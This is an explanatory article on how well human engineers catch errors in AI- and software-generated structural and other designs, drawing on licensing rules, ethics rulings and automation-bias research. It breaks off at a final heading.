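# Human review of machine-generated engineering designs: how well it works and what rewards it

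## What design review is and what machines now design

In design review, a person examines an engineering design to find errors before anyone builds or releases it. The design might be a bridge, an aircraft part, a circuit board or a program. For most of the history of engineering, reviewers checked a colleague's work, but software now produces a growing share of designs. A *machine-generated design* is a calculation, drawing, model, specification or piece of code whose content came mainly from software. The software ranges from an optimiser that searches for the lightest truss to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and operates other programs to carry it out. Engineers still check and approve these designs, at least where the law or a client requires a signature.

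### From brief to construction

A project starts with a brief, in which the client sets out what the structure or product has to do. Designers calculate forces and sizes and choose materials, now usually in a computer model, and turn the results into drawings and specifications that others can build from. Another engineer checks the design, someone with authority approves it, and construction or manufacture begins.

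*Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), part of Britain's Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, sets out who signs what for structures on motorways and trunk roads. For all but minor structures, the designer first records the type of structure, the design criteria and the methods of analysis in an "approval in principle". The designer and checker sign it, and so does the technical approval authority, which agrees proposals on the road owner's behalf. Detailed design and checking follow. The leader of the design team and a principal of the firm then certify that they have used due professional skill and care, and their counterparts on the checking side do the same. The contractor cannot start until the authority has accepted these certificates. After construction, the contractor and a separate works examiner sign a further certificate confirming that the structure matches the agreed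 documents.

The authority does not review the calculations, even if the designer submits them. This practice dates from the early 1970s, when bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during erection. The ministry at the time decided to examine criteria and methods but not computations, and to require a certificate of independent check. The designer and the checker remain responsible for the calculations even after the authority gives its acceptance.

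American building law gives one licensed person more responsibility. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, a registered professional must prepare the plans and computations or directly supervise their preparation, then sign and seal them to signify that they meet the building code and accepted practice. The City of Seattle's *2018 Seattle Building Code* makes the professional in responsible charge (the US licensing term for an engineer's direct control and personal supervision of the work) answerable for complete and accurate documents. The duty to comply falls on the owner and others responsible for the work, not on the city.

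### Three ways to check a beam

*Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) distinguishes three kinds of check. In a *self-check*, designers review their own work. An *independent check* is a detailed review by someone who did not produce the design. An *overview check* is a quick review of whether the result is plausible.

For example, a steel beam might span 8 metres and carry a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The floor weighs 4 kilonewtons per square metre. The brief describes a file store, whose contents add another 5, but the designer enters 2, a figure suitable for an ordinary office. Leaving safety factors aside, each metre of beam should carry (4 + 5) × 3 = 27 kilonewtons. The largest bending moment in an evenly loaded beam on two simple supports is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, so the correct moment is 27 × 8² / 8 = 216 kilonewton-metres.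 The designer's figure gives a load of (4 + 2) × 3 = 18 kilonewtons per metre and a moment of 18 × 8² / 8 = 144 kilonewton-metres. Every step after the first is correct, but the beam has only two thirds of the strength it needs.

A self-check could catch this if the 2 was a typing slip, because the designer knows what the number should have been. A designer who mistook the room for an office will probably reread the page and agree with it. An independent checker who starts from the brief gets 216 and sees the discrepancy, but one who starts from the designer's list of loads gets 144. An overview check works best on larger mistakes. If a slipped decimal point had turned 27 into 2.7, an experienced engineer would see that the beam was far too small for its span, but a beam sized for 144 looks like an office floor beam. Software that compares the beam with the design code would also pass it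 if it took the load from the same model.

*Independence* is the degree to which two checks fail on different errors, so that the second can catch what the first missed. A checker who starts from the brief is more independent than one who starts from the load list. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges aims for independence by having checkers do their own analysis without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. It also requires more separation between designer and checker for higher categories of structure. Another engineer from the same team may check the lowest two categories, but category 2 needs a separate team and category 3 a separate organisation. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a British professional body, has extended the idea to AI. Its guidance on language models, in *Calculation models*, advises checkers in categories 2 and 3 not to use any tool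 built on the same underlying model as the designer's, since both tools might miss the same errors.

The word "checked" can describe very different amounts of independent review. On IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, the checking engineer can declare a review of the process, spot checks on critical elements, a basic search for failures that could bring the structure down, or a full check of every element.

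Sometimes nobody checks a design. IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a case reported to CROSS, a British scheme through which engineers share safety concerns. A modelling error led a contractor to build a concrete slab with less than half the reinforcement it needed, and the slab cracked. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or an independent review of the model.

### What machines produce in 2026

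Ordinary software has sized beams for decades. Clayton (2026), in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, notes that design standards consist largely of rules and equations, so a program can choose member sizes and spacings in most common cases. Optimisers search more widely. The engineer defines the options, and a genetic algorithm, for example, generates candidate trusses, tests them and recombines the better ones. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey the field from optimisers to neural networks in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*. One network turns an architect's drawing into a layout of load-bearing walls, and another produces steel frame designs within seconds. Clayton also names tools in commercial use, including Asterisk, which the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti uses to compare concept designs,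 and Pathw.ai, which streamlines the design of structural connections.

Language models now also produce calculations, analysis scripts, drawings and reports. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) lists applications in reinforced concrete, foundations and ground modelling, and blast safety. Usually the language model writes code and a conventional program does the calculations, because developers do not trust the model's arithmetic. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that write the same kind of frame model for several analysis programs.

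Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, had a team of agents build models of ten irregular building frames from written descriptions, ten times each. They counted a run as correct only if every monitored result fell within 1% of the result from a model they had built by hand. On average, 90% of runs were correct, and each took about three minutes and cost about 19 cents. In the failed runs, the agents gave beam properties to columns, left out loads, or added loads that were not in the description. These errors are similar to the beam error above, and a careful human check for them would take far longer than three minutes. The agents ran on two small open-weight models that are much less capable than the best current models, which would probably score higher in the same set-up.

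Luo and colleagues automated more of the design process. Their agents choose the dimensions of beams, trusses and simple frames, run the analysis, draw the result and write the report. Over 44 cases, 56.8% of designs met the code when the agents worked in a single pass. Compliance rose to 98.6% with a loop in which a structural solver and a code checker return each violation, with its size, and the language model revises the design up to ten times. Swapping one language model for another did not detectably change this rate, which suggests that the gain came from the checker. But the checker tests deflection, stress and slenderness under whatever loads the model contains, so it cannot detect a misread load. To catch such errors, the system shows the user a preview of the geometry, supports and loads and waits for confirmation, so a person still reviews the step where the example beam went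 wrong.

Agents also write programs that define a part's shape. In Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), an AI system did this for part of an aircraft wing spar, and the shape passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. A conventional solver then computed the stresses, which looked favourable. Tan still referred them to an engineer's judgement because there was too little evidence that refining the model's grid would leave the results unchanged.

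In electronics, language models write circuit schematics, scripts for design software and modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. *PCBWorld* (2026) tests language-model agents and agents trained by trial and error on a later step, routing, which means drawing the copper tracks between components without breaking spacing rules. Large boards remained an open challenge for both kinds of agent.

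The most demanding recent test, *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), covers photonics, the design of devices that steer light on a chip. It gave 26 tasks to eleven combinations of AI model and agent software, with limited time and trial evaluations. In 16 of the tasks the agent had to find its own design. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, produced a valid design in all 16, meaning one that ran and broke no rule of geometry, fabrication, connection or safe operation, but only two of those designs came within 5% of every performance target. No combination passed more than five of the 26 tasks, and three combinations passed five. The targets are hard, and more time or evaluations might raise that number. Still, current agents are much better at satisfying explicit rules than at making the device perform as required, and software already catches broken rules.

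### Tools that repeat their answers and tools that may not

Deterministic software, which includes most structural solvers, returns the same answer for the same input as long as the version and settings stay the same. A genetic algorithm draws random numbers, so it repeats its results only if the user fixes the starting seed. Generative systems such as language models usually pick each piece of output by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce a different design the next time.

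A program can produce the same result every time and still be wrong. CROSS (2026) published a warning after an engineer found a steel section with wrong properties in a structural analysis program. Anyone who selects such a section gets the same wrong numbers. In Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170*, a user found that a program appeared to combine loads incorrectly. According to the commentary, software faults are relatively rare, mistakes in using software are more likely, and only people who can anticipate the output will notice either. Tan also distinguishes repeatability from validation, and treats tool qualification, aviation's term for formally approving a tool for safety-critical use, as a further step.

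Once an engineer has confirmed that a deterministic program handles a certain kind of beam correctly, they can expect it to handle the next beam of that kind correctly too. One good result from a generative system is a weaker guide to the next. Momeni and colleagues ran one model, Sonnet 5.5, three times on all their tasks. Its average score varied little between runs (0.316, with a standard deviation of 0.011), but its results on some individual design tasks varied considerably. In many current systems, a language model writes the input and a deterministic solver analyses it. If the language model leaves out a load, the solver will give the same result each time it runs that input, but the result will not account for the missing load.

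### The vocabulary of error

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of the errors in a design that the reviewer finds; older structural papers call it checking efficiency. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks as wrong. Describing a reviewer takes both rates, because someone who rejected everything would find every error but also mark every correct item as wrong.

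*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It can lead to an *omission error*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might not check the floor load because the code checker shows no warnings. It can also lead to a *commission error*, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, such as by approving a lighter beam that the software recommends even though the reviewer's brief describes a file store.

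*Over-reliance* means accepting machine output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting machine output that is right. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 terms Tan cites, called these misuse and disuse. Over-reliance alone does not prove automation bias, because a reviewer with only ten minutes might approve a bad calculation whether a person or a machine produced it. Only a comparison with reviews of human work can show whether the machine made a difference.

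### Where the disagreement lies

Clayton asks her students to debate whether a senior engineer should stamp a set of structural drawings. The engineer suspects that a junior colleague used AI to produce the design, but the member sizes and load path look reasonable.

One school of thought holds that the licensed engineer who stamps a design must answer for it, whatever tool produced it, and so must understand it well enough to accept responsibility. IStructE's guidance reflects this view. It requires a competent chartered or licensed engineer to check any work issued for review, and says a language model cannot serve as the independent checker.

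Others doubt that holding engineers responsible for a design makes them review it carefully. They think even experts are bad at supervising machines, and that a signature identifies who accepted a design but does not prove the design is correct. They would change how the review is done, for example by having the engineer estimate a beam's size before seeing the machine's answer.

A third camp would leave most of the checking to tests and independent software, which apply the same criteria however many designs they check. Engineers would decide what the tests should cover and judge whatever the tests cannot settle.

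Much of this dispute is factual. If competent engineers find nearly all the errors in a design, the case for relying on the stamp is strong, but if they find half, other checks are needed too. How much a redesigned review could gain depends on whether engineers check a machine's work less carefully than a colleague's. The dispute also depends on how pay, time pressure and the threat of a lawsuit affect the care people take, and on whether engineers who no longer produce calculations can learn to check them and keep the skill. It is unclear whether anyone can measure a reviewer's competence well enough to know who should sign. The hard question about the software is how many of the errors that matter resemble the wrong floor load, which passes every test that takes its loads from the same model.

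## The view that a licensed engineer must answer for the design

American licensing bodies hold that a competent, named person should control a design and answer for it, whatever tool produced it. Two organisations have applied this view to AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a membership body whose Board of Ethical Review publishes rulings on engineers' conduct. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), an association of 69 licensing boards, writes a model law and model rules that states can adopt.

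### What a licence adds

Under the model law, as it appears in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), applicants for a licence must meet education and experience requirements, pass examinations, supply five references and be of good character. The public therefore has some reason to think that the person who seals a design understands it. (Whether licensing examinations test the ability to find errors is a separate matter.)

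That understanding matters most where written rules don't cover the design. An NCEES task force has proposed a definition of "significant structures", which include emergency hospitals, larger schools and bridges with spans over 300 feet. Engineers who work on these structures generally have to think beyond routine specifications, manuals and guidelines. A code checker cannot do that for them, because it only compares a design with rules already written down.

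A licensing board can also take away an engineer's licence, a penalty it cannot impose on a program. The model rules require engineers to report other people's violations to the board, so their duty to the public extends beyond their own drawings.

A name on a drawing also gives people someone to question. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes contractors on freelance websites who sell engineering work under a stolen seal. If the work never arrives, or an official has a question about it, the client or official contacts the named engineer, who often has never heard of the project. People can discover the fraud through the name, but only after somebody becomes suspicious.

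None of these advantages depends on how a design was produced. A board that required direct control when engineers drew by hand can apply the same requirement to an AI agent without rewriting it for each new model. Davy McDowell, the chief executive of NCEES, calls licensure "a public trust mechanism" in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). Making engineers answer for designs gives them the authority and a motive to look carefully, but the argument doesn't establish how many errors they find when they do.

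### A careful review and a cursory one

The fullest application of this view to AI is case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. "Engineer A" is a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience and strong technical skills. A client asked Engineer A for a report on an organic contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had been observing for over a year, and for plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure.

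Engineer A was less confident as a writer and had always relied on a mentor to review drafts, but the mentor had just retired. So Engineer A used AI for both jobs, including newly released drafting software that Engineer A had not used before.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the prompts a few times and received a draft. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched to make sure the wording did not match existing text, and edited parts of the draft. The report went to the client marked as a draft, but with Engineer A's seal.

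Engineer A gave the plans much less attention, again entering the client's information but then doing only a cursory review and adjusting some elements to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked key safety features that local regulations required, and told Engineer A to revise them. The report was satisfactory apart from minor edits, though the client remarked that it seemed to have two different authors.

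The board answered three questions. The first was whether using AI for the report was ethical, and the board decided that it partly was. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had verified the text thoroughly, much as one would check an intern's draft. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the board considered tantamount to putting it in the public domain, and had left out necessary technical citations. (The board seems to lean here on the software being open source. Open-source software does not in itself publish what users type into it, so the real risk would depend on where the program ran and who kept the data.)

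The board held that using AI-assisted drafting tools to prepare the plans was not unethical in itself. It found that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents and giving them to the client. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work", and took the missed errors as evidence that Engineer A had not been diligent enough.

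The last question was whether Engineer A had to tell the client about the AI. The board concluded that there was no such duty unless the contract created one, although engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. This is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, where it said that AI had shaped both documents so fundamentally that the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted disclosure. The board therefore gives engineers no firm rule on disclosure.

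The client found the errors in the plans. Engineer A had the licence, technical knowledge and authority to reject the work, but still sealed plans that lacked required safety features. Supporters of licensing can reply that Engineer A broke the rule, and that the purpose of the ruling is to establish this. But a rule that engineers sometimes break protects the public only if someone or something else catches the errors, as the client did here.

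### Computer drafting and the design CD-ROM

The board drew on two older cases to reach these conclusions. In case 90-6, it decided that an engineer could ethically sign and seal documents made with a computer-aided drafting and design system, whether the engineer had prepared them or other engineers had done so under that engineer's direction and control. The board already expected AI to follow. It wanted engineers to have the background and training to use the new systems and to know their limits, and it worried that some would use them as a "crutch or substitute for judgement".

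In Case 98-3, an engineer received a advertisement in the post for a CD-ROM that was said to let engineers specify, design and cost any construction project by pointing and clicking, however little design experience they had. The advertisement read, "Never designed a highway before? No problem." The engineer ordered the CD-ROM and began to offer facilities design and construction services, with no experience of that work or of the software. The board found this unethical. It held that technology must never replace engineering judgement, though it did not object to computers themselves.

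NSPE distinguished Engineer A from the CD-ROM's buyer. The buyer lacked competence in the field, and using the software carefully would not have provided it. Engineer A was competent but did not supervise the work properly. AI makes this distinction more important, because a capable engineer can now receive a full set of plausible plans without having applied any of that competence to them.

### Whether reviewing a design counts as controlling it

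The main difficulty for this view is the definition of responsible charge. NSPE requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or have supervisory direction and control over the others who make them. Reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" does not qualify as responsible charge.

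A strict reading of this would rule out a common way of using AI, in which an agent finishes a design and an engineer then checks it. More careful checking would not help, because the engineer would still have become involved too late.

The board was less strict in case 24-2. Engineer A produced the report and the plans in a similar way, by gathering the client's information and entering it into the software, with a few extra prompts for the report. The big difference was that Engineer A reviewed the report more carefully. The board found that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, but that Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge of the plans. It seems to have given careful review after the fact a lot of weight, despite quoting a definition under which such review is not enough by itself. The finding on the report may still fit that definition, because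 Engineer A already knew the site well and wording a report involves fewer engineering decisions than laying out infrastructure. But the board did not offer that explanation.

The board compared AI to an engineering intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem should outline guidelines and constraints for the solution. The engineer should consider and challenge the intern's recommendations, understand the resulting work, and accept the solution only when satisfied that it meets their own standards and the profession's. The board expects the same of an engineer who uses AI.

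On this reading, setting constraints and challenging the output count as involvement if the engineer does both. For the file store beam, that might mean writing down a stored load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre before starting the agent, comparing the loads in the model with that figure, and asking for a different section if the first looks too shallow. An engineer who does this has taken part in the decisions that matter, unlike someone who only receives finished drawings for a beam that the agent sized for a load of 2 kilonewtons per square metre.

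The comparison with an intern is weaker in the middle of the process. An intern may take days over a building frame and come back with questions, so the engineer sees much of the work before it is finished. The agents that Geng and colleagues tested built a frame model in about three minutes, placing the loads and setting each member's properties without giving anyone a chance to object. An engineer can regain some control if the software stops at the right points, as Luo and colleagues' system does to show a preview of the loads. Otherwise, the engineer controls the brief and the final decision, and the agent makes the choices in between. The board did not say whether that is enough.

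An engineer who helped to set a design's assumptions can no longer check them independently. An outsider who starts from the brief can, but is not in responsible charge. One person can be in responsible charge while another checks the design independently, but the two requirements conflict if a firm asks the same engineer to direct the AI and independently check its work.

### What the boards require, and which requirements bind

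In 2025, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. Its full text accompanies *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. They must oversee and validate all critical processes, and independently check AI outputs before implementing them. Results should be verifiable, with clear records of methods, data sources and assumptions.

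The statement does not define an "independent check", which could mean anything from a second run of the same program to a separate analysis by someone who starts from the brief. It leaves the details to the member boards, urging them to write their own guidelines or rules.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors had already done so. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved on July 16, require engineers to exercise direct control and oversee all the data that goes into the AI. Engineers may use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. They should supervise work in progress as well as the final product, with the authority to change, reject or approve either. They should also record inputs and outputs, how they assessed the tool and how they validated its results. The guidelines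 are closer to NSPE's definition of responsible charge than the NCEES statement is, because they call for direction throughout the work.

The most demanding provision is that an engineer must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This is easy for the example beam, since anyone who can calculate wL²/8 can reproduce the bending moment. The provision's meaning is less clear for a truss that a genetic algorithm chose from thousands of candidates. An engineer could analyse the chosen truss with conventional software and confirm that it is strong enough, but could not realistically repeat the search by hand. If reproducing the output means confirming that the design works, the provision is demanding but workable. If it means that the engineer could have arrived at the same design alone, it would forbid many of the designs for which optimisers and AI are most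 useful. The guidelines' wording, that engineers be able to understand, replicate and "if necessary" reproduce results, does not settle which meaning is intended. Engineers must be able to reproduce an output, but the guidelines do not require them to do it every time.

These documents differ in legal force. North Carolina's administrative code binds the state's licensees and forbids them to seal a document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. The state board's guidelines explain how it applies that code to AI, so an engineer who ignores them takes a risk, but the duty itself comes from the code. In its letter of January 23, 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors told licensees that the NCEES statement was not part of Idaho law or rule. The board was sharing it for "awareness and consideration" after seeing a noticeable national increase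 in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses. It expected further guidance or regulation in the coming years.

NSPE's rulings interpret its code of ethics and are not law either. But the code requires engineers to obey state registration laws, and the board found that Engineer A had broken licensure law by failing to maintain responsible charge. So even when no AI rule binds an engineer, an older rule on sealing usually does, as in Massachusetts.

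NCEES had an opportunity to go further at its annual meeting in August 2026. It had held a workshop on AI at the previous year's meeting, according to its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025). None of the 96 motions on the 2026 agenda mentioned AI in its title, although delegates could still add business during the meeting. Separately, the law enforcement committee arranged articles about AI for the NCEES newsletter and a June webinar, which was to cover the available technology and how investigators could use it.

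The agenda did include a motion to start defining a seal in the model law as a sign that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The licensure committee proposed this because of fraud, though it acknowledged that clearer definitions would not stop people from forging seals. Its chair, Lance Kinney, raised the possibility of replacing today's seals with the kind of digital authentication banks use. That would give better proof of who approved a file, but it would not show whether that person had directed the design or had first opened the file just before approving it.

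### Surveyors in Britain and AI law in the EU

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body based in London, has gone further than the American engineering bodies by requiring firms to tell clients in writing, and in advance, when and for what purpose they will use AI. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), took effect on March 9, 2026 and is mandatory for its members and the firms it regulates. Where AI has a material effect on a service, surveyors must also use their professional judgement to decide whether the output is reliable, and record that decision in writing. Engineer A would have had to disclose the AI under this standard, whereas NSPE found no general duty to do so. However, RICS regulates surveyors, and its standard does not apply to a structural engineer who belongs only to another body.

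Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. American guidance puts nearly all of these burdens on the licensed engineer.

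An amendment has postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will probably cover few design tools. The list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply, but not a program that designs a water main or sizes beams for an office.

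### Who takes the blame

One objection is that a signature can make the wrong person responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when a highly automated system fails, blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a system that had left them with little practice at flying manually.

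An engineer could end up in a similar position. A firm might buy an AI design tool, halve the time it allows for each project and leave one engineer to seal every design. If a floor fails, that engineer's name is on the drawings. The software's developer and the managers who set the schedule are harder to identify from the drawings, though a court might still hold them liable.

One reply, based on the licensing rules, is that an engineer can leave a design unsealed for as long as it takes to understand it, whereas the crew of flight 447 had minutes to act and could not hand the aircraft back. North Carolina's guidelines call for engineers to use their authority to change or reject the work. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who had no control over a design was never in responsible charge and should have refused to seal it. Engineers are therefore blamed for deciding to seal a design. This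 reasoning fits the case of Engineer A well, since he or she chose the tools, chose to give the plans a cursory review and could have taken longer.

The reply is weaker when an employer penalises engineers for refusing designs. The legal power to reject a design is the same on every project, but someone with forty AI-generated drawings to approve by Friday cannot use it often and keep the job. Fees, insurance and the risk of discipline also affect how freely engineers use that power. The reply fails when someone else applies the engineer's seal. For cases where a seal was stolen, NCEES's law enforcement committee advises boards to keep records showing that the engineer did not perform or authorise the work, because those records may help protect the engineer against civil claims.

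Even if it is fair to blame the engineer for a design error, the error may already be in the building. An engineer who knows they will answer for a machine-generated design has a reason to study it, but may still have trouble noticing its errors.

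## The view that people supervise machines badly, and the proposals to redesign review

Sceptics of human supervision think engineers will miss a machine's errors because of the nature of the job, however motivated they are to look. The argument goes back to the early 1980s. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they cannot automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

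Operators lose the skill to take over once a computer does the work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. When someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Similarly, the engineer who can see that the file store beam is too shallow may be someone who once sized hundreds of floor beams.

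Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which after about half an hour even highly motivated people could no longer keep their attention on a display where little happened. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An engineer can likewise tick the items on a sign-off sheet without noticing what they say.

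Bainbridge also called the operator's task of checking the computer impossible. The owner installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right. Because the computer works faster and takes more variables into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only decide whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the owner thought inadequate. Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and industrial practice, and did not test it with an experiment of her own.

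### Why attention moves away from a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the results by people's limited attention. When a machine has been right for weeks and other tasks are waiting, checking it again rarely turns up anything new, so people turn to those tasks. This is sensible until the machine makes a mistake. Suppose one machine-generated design in a hundred contains a serious error, and an engineer reviews five designs a week. On average, twenty weeks will pass between errors, and each week without one gives the engineer another reason to check less.

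Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that instruction alone does not prevent it. These findings are awkward for licensing boards, which rely heavily on experience requirements and written duties. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises the review as finding that the bias tends to grow when a machine recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the user's analysis, and when it does not indicate its confidence in each case. A finished design with all the member sizes filled in usually has both features.

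Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias *weak* when people follow a machine without checking readily available contrary evidence, and *strong* when they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer who never opens the brief for the file store shows the weak form. A reviewer would show the strong form if they read "file store" in the brief, saw an office load in the model and assumed that the software must be right.

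Researchers disagree about whether people follow wrong advice from machines mainly to save effort or because they trust machines too much. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 2000 study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers found only a fairly weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following their wrong advice. The link had been strong in the group's earlier work, where people could see the contrary information without effort. Skitka's group concluded that when information is harder to obtain, vigilance and effort matter much more than belief in the computer. Checking a design's assumptions usually means searching through other documents. If the group is right, a firm would gain more by putting the design brief next to the model than by warning engineers not to trust software.

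### The cockpit experiments

The best-known result comes from a flight-simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which crews handled an engine shutdown with a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its mistaken advice to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it, compared with 25% of pilots who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

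The sample was probably very small. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short legs in a NASA simulator. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each item, and the other marked completed items by itself. If the researchers divided the crews evenly among the three checklists, each percentage comes from four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. With groups this small, a gap at least that wide would appear about half the time even if the checklist made no difference (34/70, or 49%, by Fisher's exact test). So the 1992 result shows that crews can make this mistake, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do.

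Mosier, Palmer and Degani also concluded that crews are likely to gather less information when they have to perform the steps from memory. Since this effect does not depend on computers, part of the danger may come from any procedure that lets people act without looking at the system itself.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a larger sample but tested students. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The researchers told all the volunteers that the flight instruments were 100% reliable. When the aid failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice, the students who had it did much worse than those who relied on the instruments alone, even though both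 groups could see the correct readings.

Such an aid can still help overall. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused omission errors that a general tendency towards complacency could not explain, but it modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how serious the missed errors are. With invented figures, an aid that raises the detection rate by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 38 points when it fails would break even on detection at a failure rate of 5%, because 95 × 2 = 5 × 38.

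Professional pilots make these errors too. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' 1998 study, *Automation Bias*, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew scenarios that allowed omission and commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones. They cite this as a reason not to generalise from a mammogram study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations.

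People can also trust machines too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present. More recent research on "algorithm aversion" describes people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it performs better than they do. An engineer who catches an agent leaving out a load may go on to reject good designs.

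### How far reviewing a design resembles flying

An engineer reviewing a finished design has several advantages over a pilot, because the design does not change during the review and there is time to look up the brief, repeat a calculation or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's point that people cannot check a computer applied to checking in real time. She noted that operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, and that someone who has to act quickly cannot build up that understanding. A reviewer with three days has time to build up a similar understanding of a design.

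Engineers can also confirm many designs, such as the optimised truss, by calculation, without following the machine's reasoning. The file store beam needs only one line of arithmetic, as long as the engineer uses the right load. Bainbridge's operator had no such check and could only judge whether a decision seemed acceptable.

But the problem also occurs in offices. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where several tasks competed for attention, which is more typical of a cockpit than of design review. Automation bias, however, also occurs when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in radiological cancer detection, computerised interpretation of heart traces and clinical decision support. Reading a scan is much more like reading a drawing than flying an aircraft is, so this evidence is more relevant to design review than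 the simulator results. Office workers also lose skills they don't practise.

The reviewer's job is harder than the pilot's in one respect. The students in the 1999 experiment could check the computer's advice against accurate instruments, but a reviewer may have to find the right floor load on page 40 of the brief before seeing that the model used the wrong one. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. A design agent can produce a similar effect when it revises a beam until every code check passes, because the calculation sheet then shows the same passes whether the load is right or wrong.

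The reviewer's main advantage is time, which an employer takes away by assigning too many drawings in a week. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count the resulting mistakes as automation bias if the workload was unreasonable. The distinction affects the remedy, because a warning about trusting machines doesn't help a reviewer who needs more time.

### When a law requires oversight that doesn't work

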